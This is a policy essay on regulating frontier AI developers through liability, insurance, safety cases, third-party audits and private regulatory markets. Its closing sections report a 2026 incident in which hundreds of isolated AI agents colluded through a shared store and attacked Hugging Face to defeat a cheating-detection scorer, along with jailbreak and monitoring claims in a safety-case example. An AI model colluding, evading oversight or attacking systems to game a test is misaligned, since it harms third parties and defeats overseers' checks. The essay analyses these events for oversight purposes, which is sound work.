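Liability is also a weaker incentive when the harm exceeds what the company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed people and firms that cannot pay all the damages a court might order.

In the two-track example, suppose a risky firm has assets of only 60. On Track B it pays 60 for 100 of harm, and the victims bear the other 40. On Track A the penalty is also capped at 60, so the firm pays 60 if the auditor catches it and 5 if not, or 49 on average. It therefore joins the careful firm on Track A, and the regulator learns nothing from the choice.

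The shortfall is much worse if the harm comes as a rare disaster. Suppose both firms have assets of 60, and each year the risky firm has a 1 in 10 chance of causing 1,000 of harm, while the careful firm has a 1 in 100 chance. The average harm is still 100 and 10, but neither firm can lose more than 60. Track B now costs the risky firm 6 on average and the careful firm 0.6, so both choose it and avoid the audit. If the risky firm could become careful by spending 30, it would prevent 90 of harm on average but save itself only 5.4, so it would not spend the money.

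Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, writes that firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause engage in dangerous activities too often and have too little incentive to take care. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses conditions under which such firms are too careful, but argues that this never happens when precautions make an accident less severe but not less likely.

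The largest AI developers can pay for far more damage than this imaginary firm, but not for every disaster that worries regulators. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages for a pandemic that killed a million people would be $10 trillion. A company can also move its riskiest work into a subsidiary that owns very little.

A government could require developers to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell points out that this keeps out some firms that ought to take part but lack the assets. This problem may be fairly small in frontier AI, where training a model already takes a lot of money. However, the rule would protect the biggest companies from careful new rivals.

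Compulsory insurance could cover the damage without requiring every developer to be rich. If the insurer can tell how careful a firm is, it will charge a careful firm about 10 and a risky one about 100, plus its own expenses. The risky firm then has good reason to spend 30 on becoming careful. If the insurer cannot tell, and half the firms are risky, it has to charge everyone about 55. Becoming careful then doesn't lower a firm's premium, and because the firm is insured, its own 60 is no longer at stake. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe the level of care and to weaken them otherwise.

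An insurer therefore has much the same gaps in its knowledge as the regulator. It does have its own money at risk, and it can refuse to cover a developer that will not let the insurer's experts in. But Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from companies' policies. If the law required cover that nobody would sell, insurers would in effect be banning frontier AI, with no reason to weigh its benefits to the public. If they did sell it, a large enough disaster could bankrupt them too.

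Guerreiro and colleagues also examine developers that cannot pay more than they earn from sales. Liability then makes them too willing to release risky products, and an upfront tax leads them to run beta tests that are too large. Testing with regulatory approval still works in their model, because the regulator's power to withhold permission doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay.

### Few companies to learn from

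To write the best menu, a regulator has to know roughly how many firms of each type exist and what each option would cost them. The two tracks separated firms because someone chose suitable values for the audit fee, the penalty and the harm. With only about five frontier developers and no record of catastrophes, a regulator would have to guess most of these numbers.

The Academy cites work by William Rogerson, who reduced the Laffont–Tirole menu to two contracts, one that pays a fixed price and one that repays all costs. Under certain assumptions, including that every level of efficiency is equally likely, these two contracts always achieve at least three quarters of the full menu's benefit. The regulator still has to set the fixed price sensibly. The Academy suggests that engineering models and expert opinion can narrow the range of uncertainty, though many AI experts work for the developers.

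Another reply is to stop guessing which types are likely. Guo and Shmaya (2025) study how to regulate a monopoly with a policy that works "fairly well" in all circumstances, rather than one that is ideal if the regulator's guesses are right. This seems a more realistic aim for AI regulation, although the regulator must still decide which circumstances to consider.

Having few companies may help regulators get reliable information. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) cite Callander and Li's finding that competition makes it harder for regulators to get such information from companies that know more about a technology than they do. But a regulator that can compare several similar companies is less uncertain about each of them.

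Most of these menus also require the regulator to pay companies or charge them, and regulators often lack the legal power to do either. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) gives conditions under which the best policy without such payments is a price cap. A single limit is much easier to write than a menu, but compliance with it reveals little about a company, because careful and risky companies can both comply.

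## Can developers be required to prove that their systems are safe?

A regulator can withhold permission until a developer has shown that its system is safe enough, instead of offering it incentives to reveal what it knows. Britain first formally asked this of its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and later extended the approach to offshore oil. The operator submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The evidence can only make a claim more or less probable, as Hawkins points out in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), so a safety case is not a mathematical proof.

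### How a safety case moves the burden of proof

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as a yearly chance of less than 1 in 10 million that the system causes an event killing 1,000 people or more. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence supports those claims, and the scope states the conditions under which they hold, such as who can use the model and which filters are running.

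Test results can't show that a system is safe without an argument linking them to that claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a template for AI safety cases in which evidence directly backs the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A low score on a hacking test supports that claim only if the test covers the attacks that matter and the score is low enough to rule them out, and the developer has to argue for both.

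Reviewers of a safety case start by assuming that the system is unsafe. The company has to show that its three weeks of testing were enough, or it does not get permission, whereas under a general duty to test thoroughly the regulator had to show that they were too few. The regulator also has less to write in advance, because it only sets the objective. The developer then proposes a way to show that its model meets the objective, and the regulator judges the argument.

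This gives a developer a strong reason to share evidence that its system is safe, but no reason to share evidence that it is unsafe. The regulator therefore still needs the power to inspect records and punish omissions.

### A safety case for a model that can hack

Suppose a company wants to release a model through its own website and must first show that the model does not materially help a novice carry out a cyberattack. Here, help is material if it raises a novice's chance of breaking into a small firm's network within a month by more than 2 percentage points, compared with a novice who has only a search engine and older models. The company's case covers six months of use through the website, with all filters on.

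The simplest argument would be that the model is not capable enough to help. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, and expected in 2024 that early safety cases would rely on it until models became too capable. The best models have now passed that point in hacking, so the company has to argue that its safeguards keep the ability out of a novice's hands:

| Claim | Evidence | What an outsider can check |
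|---|---|---|
| 1. The model refuses open requests for help with an attack | No failures in 3,000 requests | Repeat the test with new requests |
| 2. Novices will not find or copy a way round the safeguards (**hardest to check**) | Ten skilled testers failed, after 100 hours each | That these testers failed, but not that others will |
| 3. The harmless-looking help that remains is not enough for an attack | A trial comparing 100 novices who had the model with 100 who did not | The design and records of the trial |
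| 4. The company stops persistent users before they finish | The monitor caught 300 of 300 planted attempts | Plant more attempts |

An outsider cannot easily tell whether the testers behind claim 2 used all their skill, since some of it is tacit. Even if they did, novices can copy published jailbreaks, so claim 2 must hold against every attacker who might publish one. The trial behind claim 3 also depends on claim 2, because the novices in the trial used the model before anyone had published a jailbreak for it.

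Claim 3 is easier to check, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If 4 of the 100 novices with the model succeed and 3 of the 100 without it, the difference of 1 percentage point is within the 2-point limit, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +6 points. At the same success rates, the company would need about 2,600 novices in each group to bring the top of the interval down to 2 points.

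### When the approach fits

Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with specific rules and list six conditions that favour safety cases:

- experts do not know which precise steps would make the system safe;
- rules are hard to change once they are in force;
- developers have much better information than regulators;
- the activity is very risky;
- there are few developers to supervise;
- those developers can afford the work.

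They thought in 2024 that frontier AI probably met most of these conditions, but were less sure about the level of risk because experts disagreed about it. The attacks by escaped AI agents in 2026 have strengthened the case that the risk is high.

Because there are few developers, a regulator can review each safety case closely. If five companies each release two models a year, the regulator has ten safety cases to read, and a fairly small staff can spend months on each by working on several at once. The regulator could not do this for thousands of businesses that build products on those models.

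Developers know more about their systems than regulators do, which is a good reason to make them write the safety argument but also makes mistakes in it harder for the regulator to spot. Buhl and colleagues accept this and warn decision-makers not to rely heavily on safety cases until reviewers have enough expertise. They also note that rules are public and easy to apply consistently, whereas a safety case may be confidential, and a reviewer's discretion leaves room for favouritism. A regulator could reduce these problems by turning the best practices it finds in safety cases into specific rules for later models of similar ability.

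### Oil platforms after Piper Alpha

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring operators to write safety cases, and Britain did so in the early 1990s. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* explains that Cullen wanted to combine safety cases with prescriptive rules. Rules alone could not keep up with new technology, and even platforms that looked alike usually differed in design and equipment.

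The best study Wilkinson cites, a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, found good support for the view that the regime had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never before thought about their operations in such a structured way. Opinions were more mixed on whether the regime improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

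It is much harder to establish whether safety cases prevented disasters. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the approach in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Wilkinson quotes her claim that some industries using it, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". He replies that she gave no source and that North Sea figures do not support the claim. But his figures start in the late 1990s, after the regime began, so they cannot show what it changed. Wilkinson also helped develop the regime as an official, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

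Better data might not settle the argument, because major accidents are rare and, as Wilkinson notes, rates of ordinary workplace injuries do not track the risk of a disaster. British offshore oil offers fair evidence that writing a safety case makes companies look for hazards, but little evidence of how many lives this has saved.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, condemned the safety case in *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

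The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence team. Another defence company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Even so, the case left 40 percent of the hazards "open", including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and 30 percent "unclassified", according to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

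Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that officials signed off the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft during a PowerPoint session. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel was close to hot pipes. Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety", meaning documents that reassure people without making anything safer.

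Some of these faults were specific to the Nimrod. It was designed in the 1960s, so a safety case written after 2001 could have little influence on its design. The ministry operated the aircraft, helped write the safety case and decided whether to accept it. Wilkinson therefore considers the Nimrod safety case a badly flawed version of the approach and a poor guide to how safety cases work in offshore oil, where a separate regulator challenges each operator's case.

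But similar problems had appeared on the railways. Haddon-Cave cites Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999, where witnesses described safety cases written by outside consultants to satisfy the regulations. A former railway inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable and did not want to abolish them. He concluded that a competent one would have saved the aircraft. He wanted them to be shorter, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases" as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety.

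### Arguing for the answer you want

Leveson's best-known objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. Even an honest engineer can do this, and an AI company also has a commercial incentive to do it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who reject some criticisms of safety cases, accept this one as credible.

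Not everyone agrees that the problem is serious in practice. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 discussion among safety engineers, had seen no systematic bias in the assessors he knew, who worked the same way with or without safety cases. But the concern about bias applies mainly to the people who write a case, and good assessors can correct only the errors they notice.

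Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias is a strong regulator. He says the British and Australian offshore regimes emphasise rigorous challenge because of this bias. Hawkins instead has developers stop after adding each layer of claims and look for reasons why it might be wrong. Independent reviewers examine the case later. Hawkins also distinguishes evidence that a claim is false from evidence that the support for it is weak. In the hacking example, a police report of a novice who used the model to break into a company would count against the conclusion. Discovering that the model had recognised the 3,000 requests as a test would only weaken the support for claim 1, which might still be true.

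A regulator could also pay a critic to argue that the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a third party could write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, and the regulator would read both. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. Those risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, as in Haddon-Cave's version, so their rejection seems to be weak evidence on whether a hired critic would help. The bigger difficulty is that the critic would know less about the model than the developer does. To make the contest fair, the regulator would have to give the critic access to the model, the failed tests and the staff who ran them.

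### Safety cases for AI so far

The closest equivalent to a compulsory safety case in current AI law is the Safety and Security Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice. A developer that has signed the Code uses the report to explain to the AI Office why it judges a model's risks to be acceptable, by a standard the developer has largely set itself. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if connecting the model to new tools raises the risk. In principle, these commitments address Haddon-Cave's complaint that safety cases were left on shelves.

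A report written for a model's release can still come too late, because a model can cause harm while it is being used internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to models the company has released, but to internal use in only some cases. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

In August, OpenAI applied something like a reversed burden of proof to its own training. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The run restarted on 28 August. In September, the company said that safety cases should precede further frontier training runs. Developers would then argue for safety before taking the risk, but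 an outsider cannot apply a standard of "more evidence", and in August OpenAI decided for itself when it had enough.

Outsiders have reviewed at least one report of this kind. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR, which reviewed the report, agreed about the level of risk but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence. Such doubts matter even when the conclusion is right, because a developer may reuse the same argument for a more capable model. The review was voluntary, and Opus 4 had been on sale for about five months when the report was published.

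Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Under most of these researchers' proposals, developers would argue, once a model is finished, that tests have found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they base the argument for safety mainly on their design decisions. An AI developer could similarly explain why it removed material about biological weapons from the training data, or why it rejected a design that would have hidden the model's reasoning. Buhl and colleagues also recommend starting the case before training, though in less detail. An early start would help the regulator too, because a developer could no longer claim that a safeguard had become too expensive to add.

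### Who decides that the argument is good enough?

British offshore operators must reduce risks as far as "reasonably practicable". The phrase is vague, but Wilkinson points out that courts had been interpreting it in compensation cases for many years before Parliament based modern safety law on it. An AI regulator has no such court decisions to rely on, so it has to define "safe enough" or accept the developer's definition.

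A precise numerical target would still require judgement. No clean record could be long enough to support Buhl and colleagues' example of a 1 in 10 million annual chance, so the case would have to rest on a series of claims, and the doubts about each one add up. If a reviewer is 90 percent sure of each of four claims, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all four are true is only about 66 percent. The case could be stronger than this figure suggests, since the monitoring in claim 4 might stop a novice who had got round the safeguards in claim 2. It could also be weaker if one mistake affects several claims. Researchers have proposed more refined calculations, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results in practice. The regulator should therefore say in advance how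 confident it must be in the claims that matter most, and what happens when the evidence falls short.

A reviewer also has to notice what the argument leaves out. In the hacking example, all four claims could be true and a novice could still split an attack between two models, asking the company's model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts and a freely downloadable model for the rest. Claim 3 covers this only if the novices in the trial were allowed to use a second model. A reviewer who checks the statistics will not see the gap unless she knows how attackers work. For the Nimrod, Haddon-Cave recommended involving the people who flew and repaired it. For an AI model, the regulator could ask the engineers who trained it, the testers who attacked it and the security staff who defend other companies' networks how they would expect the model to fail.

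## What do audits add, and who should choose and pay the auditor?

A regulator reading a safety case sees only the evidence the developer chose to include. An auditor can also examine what the developer left out. Auditors check the developer's claims or practices against a stated criterion, using non-public information such as test logs, staff interviews and records of who approved a release.

An audit can establish that a claim is true or that a company followed a practice. Suppose a company's safety framework promises two weeks of attacks by skilled testers before every release. An auditor can read the testers' logs, interview them, repeat some of their attacks and report that the company kept its promise. She cannot conclude that two weeks were enough, because she checked only whether the company met the criterion it had set. An auditor who had checked Boeing against the FAA's certification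 process before the 737 MAX crashes would have had to report that Boeing followed it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with the law and industry best practice, as well as with the company's own policies. This would expose a company whose framework is weaker than its rivals', but not a mistake that the whole industry shares, so someone other than the auditor still has to decide what "safe enough" means.

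### Accurate but misleading

An audit can be right about everything it examined and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the public chatbot, while the company's own staff use a riskier model with fewer restrictions.
- The auditor tests a system on Monday, and on Friday the company loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool.
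- Each part is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help when a program feeds it the same job in small steps.
- The public service is well protected, but the computers that store the model's weights are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any filters.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came out of an internal test, so an audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change.

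### Four levels of assurance

How much a reader can rely on an audit depends on what the auditor saw and what she had to believe. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels:

| Level | What the auditor sees | What she still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents, usually over a few weeks | Most of what the company tells her | $300,000 to $600,000 |
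| 2. Moderate | Samples of training and test logs, unredacted safety cases, records of decisions and staff from several departments, over months | That the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving her | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | The inner workings of every model, and any process or decision she asks about, over several years | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
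| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and tests of the hardware itself, continuously | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, she might add that she repeated some of the company's tests, got the same results, and confirmed that customers are using the model she examined. Audits at either level can catch sloppy work, and a level 2 audit can also catch a company that reports only its best results, but neither is likely to catch a determined fraud.

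At level 3, the auditor can follow major training runs and releases as they happen. Level 4 is for situations in which the reader of the audit assumes the company will cheat if it can. The paper compares this level to the verification of arms control treaties, and suggests the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable immediately, and a few evaluators had already tried it. They expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment in both began soon. The obstacles are mainly technical. For example, nobody can yet reliably prove that a company has accounted for all its computing power, so an auditor cannot rule out a secret training run.

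The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 for the most advanced companies. The cost should not stop any company, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million, the threshold for California's heaviest duties. Several contributors work for groups that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they may gain if governments take the paper's advice, though the paper openly acknowledges that the cheaper audits prove little.

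An auditor at the lower levels relies on the company's honesty, and readers of her report rely on the auditor's honesty. If the company can replace her with someone more agreeable, even an auditor with full access may not report honestly.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the regulator.

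Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

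The researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for an audit and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
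- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers back-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors had also placed a suspicious number of readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

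| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, although the cluster of readings just under the limit did not disappear. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Changing who chose and paid the auditors made a large difference, at least in Gujarat, even though Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who suspect that auditors cannot stay impartial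 once they are deeply involved with a client.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

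The experiment tested the four parts only as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the treated plants at the start of the second year, just when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. The researchers argue that the parts also depend on one another. For example, if the plant still chose its auditor, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to auditors even with back-checks. Similarly, if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to invent the numbers.

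Gujarat's regulator later adopted much of the design. Its 2015 guidelines require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also followed advice to pay auditors a predetermined fee.

### What carries over to a handful of AI companies

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. If five developers each released two models a year and every model had a $1 million audit, the audits would cost $10 million a year. The regulator could collect $2 million from each developer and pay the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company only for level 3 audits. For lower levels, they ask for disclosure of financial ties and urgent work on other ways to pay.

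Random assignment is harder with so few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only four groups were qualified to audit a frontier developer, a company would have a one in four chance of getting its favourite, and every group would expect to audit the same company again within a few years. A lottery would still stop auditors from competing for work by being lenient. It would need to account for expertise, since a group that is good at testing for biological weapons may know little about protecting computer networks. The regulator could draw the lead auditor at random and let that auditor hire specialists.

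Back-checks work well on pollution because two competent teams with the same equipment should get nearly the same reading. Competent teams testing an AI model may get very different results, because eliciting its abilities takes skill. If the second team elicits more hacking ability than the first, the first may have been dishonest, rushed or less expert. A regulator should therefore be slow to fine an auditor for reporting a lower score than the back-check found. It can be stricter about facts that do not depend on skill, such as whether the company ran a test it reported or whether the public is using the model that the auditor examined.

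There would also be far fewer AI audits. Gujarat's regulator learned a lot about each auditor by checking a random 20 percent of readings, because each auditor filed so many. An AI auditor might do three audits a year, and if each had a 20 percent chance of being checked, she would have about an even chance of getting through the year without a check. But if the whole industry had only ten audits a year, the regulator could repeat part of every one.

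Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was able and willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10 percent of the plants that later submitted audits. If an AI regulator cannot delay a release or impose a fine large enough to change a developer's behaviour, better audits may give it more accurate information about problems without reducing them.

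### Letting private regulators compete

In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a "regulatory market", which would give private organisations more responsibility than an auditor has. The government sets the outcomes that AI companies must achieve and licenses private regulators to check them. Every company must hire one of these regulators, which may have the power to demand audits, impose fines or revoke a company's permission to operate. The private regulators compete, so they have a reason to find better and cheaper ways of testing. The government still has to know whether the private regulators are doing their job, though it does not need to know how to test a model itself.

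Companies may shop for the most lenient regulator, as Gujarat's plants shopped for auditors. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked how the government could pay private regulators so that they take their work seriously. In their mathematical model, a careful regulator spends more on staff and tools than a careless one and catches more unsafe companies. Companies can see which regulators are careful, but the government cannot see this directly. In the most interesting cases, companies behave safely only if their regulator is careful.

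Suppose careful checking costs 1 unit more than careless checking, a careless regulator never catches anyone, and the government's payment is 1.2 units. The private regulator's profit would then be:

| When the government pays | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless the regulator missed an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

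Paying every regulator rewards carelessness. Paying regulators only when they catch an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call a bounty, also fails. Once a regulator becomes good at catching unsafe companies, the companies act safely and there is nobody left to catch. The regulator then earns nothing from the expensive tools it bought, so it stops investing, and the companies return to unsafe practices. A bounty could also tempt a regulator to exaggerate problems at a safe company.

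The third scheme, which they call a vigilant incentive, pays for deterrence. A careful regulator keeps its payment because the companies it watches are behaving. A careless one loses the payment when the government finds an unsafe company that it missed. Careful work is then more profitable as long as

payment > extra cost of careful work / (1 − p²)

where p is the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company anyway. The model squares p because two companies compete in each race, and the regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both when both are unsafe. If p is zero, any payment above 1 is enough. If a careless regulator would catch half of the unsafe companies by luck, the payment has to be above 1.33.

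Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copy their highest-earning peers. With bounties, the regulators ended up careless and the companies behaved as if there were no regulation. Vigilant incentives made many regulators careful and reduced unsafe behaviour, but did not eliminate it. When every company has been safe for a long time, a regulator can cut its effort without losing its payment, and some companies eventually become unsafe again.

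### What the model assumes

The vigilant scheme works only if the government can discover what a private regulator missed. Bova and colleagues accept that this requires a government that understands the latest systems and monitors companies itself. Otherwise, a missed failure in frontier AI might be discovered only when it caused a disaster, and taking back a $1 million fee would do little to make up for that. Gujarat's back-checks seem a better model, since they find an auditor's mistakes within weeks. Its accuracy bonus also avoided the weakness of a bounty, because auditors earned as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as for correctly reporting a dirty one.

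The model also matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. Bova and colleagues expect that in an open market, companies would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favourably. If a government adopted vigilant incentives but let each company pick its regulator, companies would still have a reason to do this. The model does not include bribes, or a developer so large that a private regulator could not survive without its business.

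In the model, a regulator can also lose its incentive to be careful when some companies would be reckless even under careful regulation, which should worry anyone who cares mainly about catastrophes. A careful regulator that catches 60 percent of unsafe behaviour would usually miss at least one of these companies, lose its payment and make an average loss of about 0.57, so it would do better to become careless. The payment would have to rise from 1.2 to about 2.8 before careful work was worthwhile. Bova and colleagues see an advantage in this, because regulators in the model mostly become careless where society would gain more from fast progress than from caution. They conclude that a regulatory market handles uncertainty better than a government regulator that always checks carefully, even though the government regulator prevents more unsafe behaviour.

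But they add that once the harm to outsiders is large enough, overregulation is no longer an important concern. For a model that could help start a pandemic, their own analysis therefore supports much higher payments and weakens the case for preferring a market to a strict public regulator.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what happened but does not check OpenAI against a criterion, so it is not strictly an audit. It is still one of the best examples of what outsiders can learn with access to a frontier developer's records.

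They found that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating through a shared software store. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most had been working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known software flaws. Some of its tasks were unintentionally impossible.

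The agents soon worked out how to generate the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed an automatic scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They formed large teams to find a way round this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

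The report also contains facts that would help a regulator judge how careful the company had been. In June, according to METR, agents had used the same kind of software store to leave each other messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and replaced the store with a fresh copy. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating through the store again.

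METR says that additional visits to OpenAI led it to expand and revise the report significantly. OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out that this sample was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in total, and supplied a broader set of 1,196 records that partly overlapped with the first. The first sample was not representative, but a level 2 auditor would have had to assume that it was.

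The investigators also tested whether the second set was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the message board. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a company had left anything out, if she had a second source of records to compare with the first.

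### What they could not check

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. By agreement, the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs would prevent another attack. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and they could not search the company's systems themselves. They had to take OpenAI's word for several facts, including that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July, when OpenAI wiped the old message board.

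Even the records the auditors had were too long for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. METR found that these agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that its own agents had lied. Using AI makes a small team much faster, but the auditors then need to know whether they can trust a model supplied by the company they are investigating.

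OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although it had agreed to let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work. The two sides negotiated wording to show where OpenAI had made cuts. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

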